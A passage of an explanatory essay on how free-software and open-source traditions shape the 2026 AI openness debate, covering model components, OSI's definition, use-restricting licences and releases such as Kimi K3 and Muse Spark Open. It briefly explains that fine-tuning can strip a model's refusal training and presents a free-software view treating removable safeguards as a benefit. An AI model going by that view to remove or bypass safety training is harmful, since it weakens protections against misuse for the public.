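# How the open source and commons movements shaped the debate over AI openness

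## What can be opened in an AI model, and who disputes it

The debate over AI openness is about which parts of an AI model its developer should publish and what others may then do with them. In July 2026 it became a dispute between governments. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a language model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its American rivals. Eleven days later, Moonshot let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Just Security reported that US officials accused the company of theft for using the output of a model made by the American company Anthropic. Microsoft, Nvidia and many other companies warned against premature restrictions on open models in a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

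The signatories began their letter with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, and much of the argument about AI comes from earlier arguments about software. In software, openness meant access to the source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. In *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, Jeffrey Young (2026) explains that the free software movement's four freedoms (to run, study, modify and share a program) depended on having this code. A language model also has source code, but most of what makes the model useful is not in that code.

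### The parts of a model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. Given some text, the program uses the weights to calculate the next token (a word or part of one), then the one after that. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next token throughout trillions of tokens of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. The developer then has the training data, the training code, the weights, the code for running the model and usually some documentation, and can publish or withhold each of them separately.

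Few developers publish all five. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi came close in November 2026 with a family of six models. Its paper, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists each item released and its size.

The training data comes to 21.6 terabytes of web pages, worked mathematics, program code and a great deal of text that other models generated. It would fit on a large hard drive, so keeping a copy is cheap, although Young mentions that some developers doubt whether distributing such datasets is feasible. With the data, a researcher can check, for instance, whether the model copied a passage from a book or was trained on the questions in a test. For the later stages of training, the K2 Team published only the programs that produce the data, so anyone who wants that data has to run them.

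Anyone can read published training code for free, but running it takes a lot of chips. Some of the best figures come from Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the announcement of five small models that Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released on 30 November 2026. Pretraining the smallest took about a day on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The largest is ten times the size and took about a week on sixteen such servers, which is more than a hundred times as much chip time. Kimi K3 has roughly a thousand times as many weights as that largest Olmicro model. So many people could study a full set of code and data for a model near the frontier, but very few could afford to rerun the training. Ai2 itself depends on large grants for this kind of work. Its *Open by design* (2026) puts the funding for its open research infrastructure at $152 million, from the US National Science Foundation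 and Nvidia.

Most people who want an open model want the weights, because the expensive part, training, is already done. The K2-Horizon weights range from 2.2 gigabytes, about the size of a film, to 758 gigabytes, and the Kimi K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. They can also examine its inner workings, though this is difficult because billions of numbers are harder to read than source code. Scientists also value being able to rerun exactly the same model years later. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used language models to imitate survey respondents, contrasts open weights, which a researcher can keep fixed and rerun indefinitely, with commercial services whose models can change over time.

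A model's final weights show little about how it developed, so researchers also want checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. Ai2 complains that outsiders often get only the final weights, and it published 1,707 checkpoints with Olmicro so that people could look for the point when an ability appears.

The code for running a model is the least disputed part, since several free programs can run one. The hardware, however, costs money. The K2 Team built its smallest model for phones, the next two for ordinary consumer machines and the largest for servers with several AI chips. Kimi K3 needs far more than a home computer, and Nvidia (2026) tested it on eight of its GB300 chips. Anyone may download it, but most people who use it will pay to use someone else's copy. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that seven hosting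 companies were offering it within hours of its release, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

Finally, a developer can publish documentation, including a model card that describes the model's design, intended uses and test results, and a data sheet on where the training text came from. Developers of closed models can publish these too, and some open-weight releases include little documentation. Nvidia's page on Kimi K3, for example, lists both the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected and labelled it as "Undisclosed".

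### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour for a small part of the cost of the original training. It uses the same method with a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as legal documents or conversations in a language that the model handles badly. The K2 Team reports that its largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in the main stage and 330 billion, about 2% as many, in the final round of fine-tuning. The team was preparing that model for general release, and an outsider with one narrow purpose can use far less data. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, customising a model typically takes much less skill, money and computing power than training one, and the gap is likely to keep widening.

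Some alterations need no new training examples. A user can round the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, or merge the weights of several related models into one. The K2 Team merged five specialised versions of its largest model in a few minutes.

Distillation also trains a model, but on another model's outputs. In the simplest version, the developer asks the older model a very large number of questions (millions, according to TechRadar) and trains the new model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models, usually to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a big one. The K2 Team used a form of distillation to finish its smallest model.

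US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is widespread in both countries, in a statement translated as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Distillation makes the distinction between open and closed models less clear, because it requires only the older model's answers, not its weights, and every company that sells access to a model sells its answers. The new model imitates the older one's behaviour and is not a copy of it, but a good imitation may be enough for a competitor.

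### From closed service to full release

AI developers can publish all, some or none of a model's parts, and three releases from the second half of 2026 show how much their choices can differ.

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is a closed model. Customers send text to Anthropic, or to a licensed host such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and get text back, but they never hold the weights. They pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Access to closed models can also vary. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all customers because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mythos is an example of structured access, in which the developer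 gives chosen people controlled access without publishing the weights. A developer can also stage a release, widening access over weeks or months while researchers look for problems at each step.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, but Moonshot's licence requires some companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. The requirement applies to any company that sells access to AI models and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison is not fond of the licence, but he credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

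Olmicro is fully open, with weights, checkpoints, training data, code and test results all public. K2-Horizon is nearly as open, and its licences allow commercial use. The largest Olmicro model is meant for research, and nobody would choose it over Fable 5.2 for hard work, so K2-Horizon is a fairer test of how capable a fully open model can be at present. Its largest model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of how well models use software tools. Moonshot's own results, published in July with Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, give 76.5 for K3 and 77.9 for Claude Fable 5. Some of that difference must come from size, since K3 is more than seven times as large, and a single test is weak evidence. Still, someone who insists on having every part will usually have to accept a weaker model for now.

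An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Open-source AI must come with the parts and permissions people need to use, study, modify and share it, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A release can fall short on the parts, the permissions or both. When Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023 with weights and the code to run it, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, objected to the licence because it ruled out commercial use. Kimi K3's licence restricts some businesses, and its training data is also private. People disagree about which parts a developer must publish to call a model open source, and above all about whether these include the training data. Ai2 says that "open weights alone aren't enough".

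### What changes once the weights are public

Governments have paid most attention to the weights, since their release is what makes a model usable by strangers. NTIA named three consequences.

Other people can customise an open-weight model in ways its developer did not plan, which is the main attraction for a hospital or a small software company. They can also remove its safeguards, because a model refuses dangerous requests only as a result of training, and further training can undo this. They can then share the altered model. Users get around the safeguards of closed models as well, usually with cleverly worded requests, but NTIA judged that open-weight models had significantly fewer safeguards overall.

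The developer also can no longer control or see what people do with the model. It cannot ban an abusive user or withdraw the weights. Taking the files off a website does little once others have copies, which the French company Mistral emphasized by releasing its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The developer of a closed model can shut it off. In June 2026, according to Newswav's *‘Dangerous’ AI ban could leave US defenses exposed, experts warn*, a US order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting both off for every customer. No comparable order could have recalled Kimi K3 from the people who had downloaded it. The episode also shows why a business might not want to depend on a service that can disappear suddenly.

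Finally, users can run the model on machines of their own choosing, so their data need not go to the developer. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* describes a typical case. Nextcloud makes collaboration software for public bodies, including Germany's federal government, and bundles a small Ai2 model that its customers can run themselves. This privacy protects criminals' requests as well as civil servants' files. NTIA added that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so a model's size affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can limit its spread. The authorities would therefore have some ability to limit the spread of a model as big as Kimi K3, but hardly any for one that fits on a laptop.

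### The parties

Free software advocates hold that a program's users are entitled to the four freedoms, and some now extend this principle to AI. Marcel Klehr, an engineer at Nextcloud, cites the freedoms to explain why the company wants models that its users can inspect and reproduce. Open source advocates, and the many firms that build on open-source software, put more weight on practical benefits such as lower costs, competition and independence from any one supplier. Commons advocates see data and models as resources that a community should share and govern by its own rules, not just leave open to anyone. Builders of decentralised AI want to spread the training, operation or governance of models among many independent parties. The safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and laboratory staff whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. Some of them would limit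 the release of the most capable models' weights because nobody can undo a release.

These groups overlap, and commercial interests do not fully explain the divisions between them. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, two companies that work on decentralised training, signed the July letter alongside Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, whose most capable models are closed, also signed it, but Anthropic did not.

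## Software freedom: the right to use, study, modify and share a model

The argument about software began with Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Artificial Intelligence Lab. By the early 1980s, software sellers were keeping source code to themselves and making users agree not to share programs. Stallman resigned and began to write GNU, a complete operating system that anyone could copy and change. In *The GNU Manifesto* (1985), he based the project on the golden rule, which he said required him to share any program he liked with other people who liked it. He also promised that anyone who needed a change in GNU could make it or hire someone to make it, without depending on whoever owned the source code.

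Stallman later turned this into a general claim about power. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, he wrote, "If the users don't control the program, the program controls the users." The developer can use the program to spy on people or restrict what they do. One of his examples is Amazon's Kindle reader, which has a back door that can erase books. He objects to the power itself, even when the developer behaves well, and expects it to corrupt whoever holds it.

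His remedy is the four freedoms, which the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines as follows:

- Freedom 0: to run the program for whatever purpose you like.
- Freedom 1: to study the program's workings and alter them.
- Freedom 2: to pass copies on to other people.
- Freedom 3: to pass on versions that you have altered.

The numbering starts at 0 because the movement had only three freedoms until about 1990, when it added the freedom to run a program and put it before the others. Freedoms 1 and 3 are of little use without the source code. Freedoms 2 and 3 exist so that people who cannot program can benefit from changes that others make. A program that lacks even one of the four is nonfree.

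These freedoms belong to people who have a copy. In Stallman's view, someone who writes a program and keeps it private wrongs nobody, so his principles don't support demanding that a laboratory publish its weights. He does object to services that do people's computing for them. If a company's server translates your text, the company controls that work just as it would through a proprietary program. A closed model fails this standard completely. People who use Kimi K3 through a hosting company are not much better off, although they can change hosts.

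### Copyleft and the Open Source Definition

Stallman kept the copyright on GNU and attached a licence to it. If he had put it in the public domain, a company could have changed it and sold the result without source code, and the buyers would have had none of the freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that anyone may use and change a copylefted program, but anyone who redistributes it must do so under the same terms, so every later version stays free. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License, or GPL. Copyleft depends on copyright, because without copyright nobody would need the licence. The GNU Project prefers copyleft but also accepts licences that let people keep their modified versions private.

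In February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would release its web browser's source code, a group of programmers met in Palo Alto to find a label with more appeal to business than "free software". They chose "open source", and later that month Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI). OSI's own history (Open Source Initiative, 2006) traces its definition to Debian, a version of Linux built by volunteers. Perens had drafted guidelines for deciding which programs Debian could include, and its developers approved them in 1997. OSI removed the references to Debian and called the result the Open Source Definition. The rule that a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons" appears word for word in both documents.

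The reasons given for the rules changed more than the rules did. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires source code on the grounds that programs evolve faster when people can easily modify them, and it allows every field of use so that commercial users feel welcome. Perens soon became uneasy about the new emphasis, and by February 1999 he was asking people to return to the older term, "free software", in *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*. For the next 25 years the disagreement hardly affected which programs qualified, since nearly all open-source programs are also free software.

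### The preferred form for making modifications

Both definitions had to specify what counts as source code, because otherwise a developer could comply by publishing deliberately unreadable code. They use nearly the same test, which is that source code is the preferred form of a program for making changes to it. The GNU Project adds that whatever form a developer changes to develop a program is the source code of that version. Because the test depends on what people do with a file rather than what kind of file it is, it could be applied beyond software. The GNU Project's *Applying Copyleft To Non-Software Information* had already used it for works other than programs.

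Programmers change an ordinary program by editing its source code, which a compiler then turns into an executable. Nobody who had the source would choose to edit the executable, which Stallman describes as a series of numbers that a computer runs efficiently and a human can barely understand.

A model's weights are hard to read, but people often modify them by fine-tuning, as the original developer does. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, record the objection that people have made thousands of versions of Meta's Llama models without the training code. But the weights do not show which training text a fact or prejudice came from, and someone who wants a model that was not trained on a particular book has to train a new one.

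Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training, so another team can use the same method on its own data, though it will get a different model. With the training data, researchers can check what a model was trained on, remove something and train again if they can afford to, and run experiments. For example, researchers using Ai2's Olmo added new information to its training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot it.

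Source code can be used to study, adjust and rebuild a program, but these tasks require different parts of a model. Weights are best for adjusting a model and data is best for studying it, while rebuilding it takes both the code and the data. Whether the training data belongs to the "preferred form" for modification therefore depends on the kind of modification, a distinction that the older software definitions did not need to make.

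Some people on OSI's forum denied that models are like software. In the thread *Training data access*, one participant argued that a trained model is not even analogous to binary code, because its mathematical operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But a processor's instructions are exactly defined too, and executables are still hard to understand. A commenter on Debian's draft policy made a better argument in Debian's *Explain why freedom matters here*. Website moderation software may contain a model that looks like mere data, but the model decides which comments stay up. If the point of software freedom is control over what a computer does, users need some control over the model.

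### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on the question in 2022 with podcasts and panels. It proposed to finish in 2025, but its partners thought this too slow, since companies were already misusing the term and European regulators might write their own definition. According to OSI's account of the process, its board set a deadline of October 2024 and required that the definition have supporters among the people who build, deploy, use and are affected by AI, and that it fit some existing systems.

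In February 2024, volunteers in four groups studied the language models Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, and the computer vision library OpenCV. They voted on which components a person needs in order to use, study, modify and share a system. The vote classed the weights and the code for training and running the model as "required", but training datasets as only "maybe required". The Open Source Initiative admits that it set the cutoff just above datasets arbitrarily, to see whether models that were clearly not open source would qualify under a rule that didn't require datasets.

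Volunteers then tried the draft on 13 systems, though most could not finish because they could not find the documents they needed. Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM had the required components, but its licence did not qualify. The exercise showed that the draft sorted well-known models roughly as OSI's members would have, but it did not test whether users of a passing model could do everything that users of a free program can.

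OSI published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. Its debts are explicit: a footnote credits the four freedoms to the Free Software Definition, and the phrase "preferred form" comes from the Open Source Definition. The Open Source Initiative requires three things for that form:

- Data information, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It includes a complete description of all the data and lists of where to get whatever is public or for sale.
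- The complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence.
- The parameters, such as weights, under terms that OSI approves.

A description can therefore take the place of data, and OSI's reason is mainly legal. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes:

| Class of data | Example or meaning | What the developer owes |
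|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, change and reshare it | The data itself |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Personal data such as patients' records | A detailed description |

The first row goes further than the definition, whose text asks for descriptions and lists and nowhere obliges a developer to publish a dataset.

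Laws often let a developer train on material that it may not republish. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of European copyright law, which permits text and data mining but not redistribution of the texts. Patients may agree to let their records be used for training but not published. OSI expects that a hospital with a good enough description of the training data could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. OSI also argues that if open-source AI could use only data that everyone may reshare, it would be confined to a tiny niche, while makers of closed models trained on everything else.

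Some of the software tradition did not carry over to AI models. Source code lets anyone inspect and rebuild a program, whereas a description of training data lets a skilled and well-funded person build something similar. Copyleft is also less certain to work for model weights. OSI's definition allows licences that require modified versions to stay open, but such licences rely on copyright, and OSI takes no position on whether copyright covers weights.

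The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded, has tried to apply copyleft through a model's training data. It holds the copyright in a biography of Stallman and found that Anthropic's training data included the book. The book's licence requires derivative works to remain free. TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) reports that the foundation urged Anthropic and similar developers to give users their models, training settings and source code. The licence could compel this only if a court treated a model as a derivative of the books it was trained on.

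### The critics and OSI's reply

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, had always been able to tell people that anything OSI called open source gave them all the rights they deserved. He says OSI's definition of open source AI means he no longer can. His main objection, in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024), is that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training data. He blames the definition on OSI's insistence that some existing system must qualify, which he believes biased it towards accepting whatever the first companies had done. He also asks where the novelists, painters and musicians were when programmers decided how to treat data made from their work.

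Kühn is not certain what the right rule is. His ideal is freely licensed, public training data, but he thinks that turning data into a table of numbers raises harder questions than compiling a program, and that good answers may take a decade. He wanted OSI to withdraw the definition and reissue it as recommendations. That seems more defensible than demanding a stricter definition immediately, because it does not require anyone to have solved the problem.

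Debian needs permission to distribute copies of everything it includes. In the OSI forum thread *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, one critic proposed a compromise that would require model developers to provide datasets but let them use any publicly available text. Another participant liked the idea but pointed out that Debian still could not host such data, even in its section for nonfree material, because being able to read a web page does not give anyone the right to distribute copies. A 2025 proposal for a vote among Debian developers set a stricter test, which, according to its appendix, some models might fail even if they met OSI's definition.

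*Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype* (Zacchiroli, 2025) shows how hard it is to decide whether to require open data. Stefano Zacchiroli has led Debian, served as a director of OSI and helped write OSI's definition. He criticises its rule on data, although OSI lists him as an endorser. He imagines a country that sensibly allows only free software in its public services. Under a strict definition that requires open data, the country could not use an AI system that saves lives but was trained on private records. Zacchiroli does not think this proves OSI right. He mentions the alternative of grading models by degrees of openness, which OSI rejected because it holds that a system either is open source or is not.

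The FSF handles the medical case more neatly than OSI, which stretched the term "open source" to cover the hospital's model. According to a post on OSI's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, the FSF will not call a machine-learning application free if its training data is nonfree. But the OSPO Alliance's slides also quote the FSF as accepting that, where the data is personal medical data, using such an application "could be ethically excusable". This approach works well for a person deciding what to run, but less well once a law gives benefits to "open source" systems, because officials then need to know what the label covers.

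Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, thinks AI did not need a separate one. A year after the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its AI definition, he and Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, told the open-source news site FOSS Force that they had not changed their minds. Perens observed that OSI had hoped to reduce "openwashing", the practice of calling something open source when it is not, but still complained of it in its anniversary report. Brock would define openness separately for software, data and models because the law treats them differently.

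Others complain that the definition is too strict, because none of the leading commercial releases meets it. Critics on OSI's forum also accused Meta's employees of using the votes to keep training data out of the definition. Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, and only that group could cast negative votes. OSI later removed the negative votes, but the result stayed the same. The finished definition excludes Llama 2, so what Meta gained is unclear.

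OSI's main reply is that the critics have mistaken training data for source code. It argues that developers do not program a model by writing its data, and that even they struggle to repeat a training run exactly. The Open Source Definition never required that outsiders could rebuild a program exactly either. It only made this possible, and OSI says that data information does the same. A defence on the All Things Open conference site likens OSI's rule to the GPL's definition of source code. The comparison does little to support the rule, because the GPL requires the source code of every module and would not accept a detailed description in place of a missing one.

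By 2026 OSI was spending more of its effort arguing against people who call open-weight models open source. After the summer's dispute over Kimi K3, it published *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* on 16 September 2026. OSI agrees that open weights widen access and help competition, and that users can run and fine-tune such models as they like, but it maintains that users can modify them only in part and cannot fully study them. As an example of what fuller openness permits, it cites the Olmo experiment on memory. That experiment needed the complete training data, which OSI's definition does not require, so critics of the definition could cite it too.

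### Licences that forbid harmful uses

The FSF and OSI agree that an open licence cannot limit what people use a program for. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman concedes that people will do terrible things with free software, but he thinks a licence is the wrong tool for stopping them. A clause against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. A clause against torture would fail against a state that tortures, because the author would have to enforce it in that state's courts. People also disagree about what is harmful. An operating system contains hundreds of components, and if one banned animal experiments and another banned military use, nobody could rely on the whole system. Finally, he thinks developers should not have such power over others, just as the maker of a pen should not decide what its owner writes.

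In *The Open Source Definition*, Perens (1999) describes how the University of California at Berkeley released a program for designing electronics under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. The restriction stayed after apartheid ended, and everyone who built on that version had to repeat it.

The Responsible AI Licenses, known as RAIL, challenged this consensus. In 2022 BigScience, an international group of researchers, released BLOOM under one, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used another. Both licences let people use, change, share and sell the model, subject to a list of prohibited uses. One clause quoted by Zacchiroli forbids spreading false information "with the purpose of Harming others". According to the software company Sonar, anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes such a model must pass on the restrictions, much as copyleft requires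 people to pass on permissions. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell recalls that the GPL also began as licences for particular projects before becoming a standard form.

Supporters see these licences as a way for many developers to share responsibility for AI. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, calls them "social vehicles toward decentralized control of AI". They spread quickly, and by January 2024 about 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had one, according to *Position: Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*. That paper favours standard wording, which would partly address Stallman's worry about hundreds of incompatible rules. A French government centre for digital regulation prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical use.

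A licence will not deter an anonymous fraudster, but a clause against crime prediction might keep a company with a legal department from building such a product, because the company has something to lose. It is unclear how often this happens. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), which cites the French preference with approval, concedes that more research is needed on how well the licences work. Mitchell suspected from what one of the licences left out that its drafters may have wanted to express concern more than to pursue offenders.

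In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation called "Responsible AI" licences, which restrict harmful uses, nonfree and unethical. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it also complained that they do not require the release of what users need to control their own computing, including the training data and source code. That may be a fair criticism of the name, but the licences were never meant to give users that control.

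The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) includes a survey of how developers now license their models. Gabriel Toscano, a Duke University student mentored by OSI, examined about 20,000 Hugging Face models that turned up in searches for "open" or "open source". The most common licence was Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence, which about 23% of the models used. Toscano gives the share with no licence as half in one place and 60% in another. Without a licence, users can't be sure what they may do with a model.

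A small but growing share of models had custom licences, which often use the language of the four freedoms and then limit them. One licence for Alibaba's Qwen models restricts products with more than 100 million active users, and Meta's Llama licence has a similar limit at 700 million. DeepSeek's and Grok's licences refer to acceptable-use policies, often on separate web pages that the company can change later. The confusion Stallman predicted has partly come about, but commercial interests account for much of it. Zacchiroli thinks the situation has improved since RAIL was the usual choice, as more developers adopt ordinary permissive licences.

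### Black boxes and bad users

In a 1994 essay on the GNU Project's site, Stallman complained that software owners usually deliver "a black box that we can't study or change". Jason Self, writing for the FSF, called machine learning "the most profound black box ever created", as quoted in Manual do Usuário's *Your digital life isn't yours*. Both see the chief danger in systems that affect people's lives but that those people cannot inspect or alter. Free software advocates often add that having many inspectors helps find more faults, but Stallman's case does not depend on this. He finds even the word "advantages" too weak for a question of freedom.

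Perens and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) treat misuse by users as a separate problem and leave it to the law. In 1999, Perens considered the risk that someone might hide malicious code in an open program, and answered that criminal law covers such acts. To make this workable, he had Debian verify the identity of everyone who maintained its software. OSI takes a similar position on AI, and its FAQ calls responsible development and regulation "a separate conversation" from the definition.

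This way of thinking has an awkward consequence for safeguards. The GNU Project concludes that a program whose code arbitrarily rejects certain meaningful inputs can still be free, because users can remove the "nuisance code" and share the result. A model trained to refuse some requests is in much the same position, at least to a user who thinks the refusals arbitrary. The developer may include them, but the user must be able to remove them. On this view, the ability to remove safeguards, which the safety community regards as the main drawback of releasing weights, is part of what makes a release worthwhile.

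Stallman allows developers to prevent harm in advance only by choosing which functions to build. The developer of a text editor can do this easily, but the developer of a language model has less choice because, as OSI stresses, a model acquires its abilities during training, often in ways nobody predicted. The law must deal with other harms after they occur, as it does with what people write with pens. This can work for AI if the authorities can find the offender and the harm is small enough that punishment afterwards is an adequate response.

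## Open weights as shared industrial infrastructure

Many companies that depend on free software have no opinion on whether proprietary software is unjust, and OSI's founders had such companies in mind in 1998. Netscape was opening its browser's source code at the time, largely because it was losing the market to a rival browser that Microsoft gave away. The founders decided to recommend open source to other firms on similar commercial grounds and to leave aside Stallman's claim that users are entitled to the code.

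### Why companies pay for software that rivals can use

Eric Raymond, one of those founders, pointed out in his 1999 essay *The Magic Cauldron* that most programmers write software for their employer to use, not to sell. A company loses no sales by giving such software away, and it can save a lot by sharing the cost of writing it. Suppose ten web-hosting companies each need a server program that would cost $10 million to write. If they write it together, each pays $1 million and has nine other teams looking for faults. None of them would have a better program than the others, but this hardly matters if customers choose a host for its price and service. Raymond's real example was Apache, a web server that its users maintained together.

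Copyleft can make this kind of cooperation safer. Because Linux is under the GPL, contributors need not worry that a rival will sell their work as a closed product. But firms also cooperated on Apache without copyleft, so they don't always need that protection.

Some companies fund free software because it helps them sell something else. IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. It made its money from servers and consulting, and a customer who pays nothing for an operating system has more to spend on both. The programmer Joel Spolsky generalized this in 2002, arguing that a company gains when the things people buy alongside its product become cheaper. By this reasoning, a company that sells AI chips should want models to be free.

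Many people in the industry expected Linux to fail. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries recalls recruiters telling him in 1998 that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary system that has since almost disappeared. Microsoft's leaders called Linux a "cancer", but it now runs most of Microsoft's own cloud. Jeffries, who used to work for the Linux company Red Hat, thinks people who want to restrict open AI are repeating the old sales talk against Linux. He is right that some confident predictions about Linux were badly wrong, but they were mostly about whether an open system could be reliable and secure. Much of the worry about open models is that they will work well for criminals too.

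### Meta and the Linux comparison

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of this comparison in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Meta's Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. He recalled that the big technology companies had each built a closed version of Unix before Linux overtook them all, and he expected AI to develop in a similar way. He gave commercial reasons for Meta to release its models. Meta did not sell access to them, so it would lose little revenue, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's platform as it depended on Apple's phones. It had also saved billions by publishing its server designs, which suppliers then adopted as a standard. He also argued that open source would benefit the public by ensuring that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

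The comparison with Linux is weakest on cost. Thousands of programmers at competing firms write Linux, and each improvement can go into the version that everyone uses. Meta alone paid for Llama's training. Outsiders made thousands of fine-tuned versions, but Meta could not simply merge them into its next model as Linux's maintainers merge code. Llama therefore fits only the part of Raymond's argument about selling something else. That part gives a company a reason to release models only while doing so helps its other business.

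Reviewers widely panned Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025, and that July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because only a few selected partners outside Meta could build on it.

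In August 2026 Meta changed course again by releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Glimmer's weights came under the Apache 2.0 licence. On the same day Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026), opposing "centralizing superintelligence". *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, and suggests that the company might be trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

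Meta kept the promise, but only after it had announced a more capable series of models on 12 October, which it offered through a paid service (*Muse Wonder*, Meta, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta wants to keep the newer model proprietary. On 15 October, Meta published the older model's weights, with extra safety training (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, Meta, 2026).

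The licence for Muse Spark Open is less generous than Glimmer's. Riley (2026) explains in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that any company that sells the model as a hosted service and has taken in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Meta. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 uses the same figure. Meta also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. It forbids military and critical infrastructure uses, so the licence would fail OSI's test.

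In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, but it beat every listed rival on a test of software tool use. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Excluding those two, he counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one.

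### Kimi K3 and reports of a ban

That gap embarrassed American companies most in July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. The model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web programming, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, responded on 17 July that America was "tying itself in knots" with rules on AI. On 19 July, he accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

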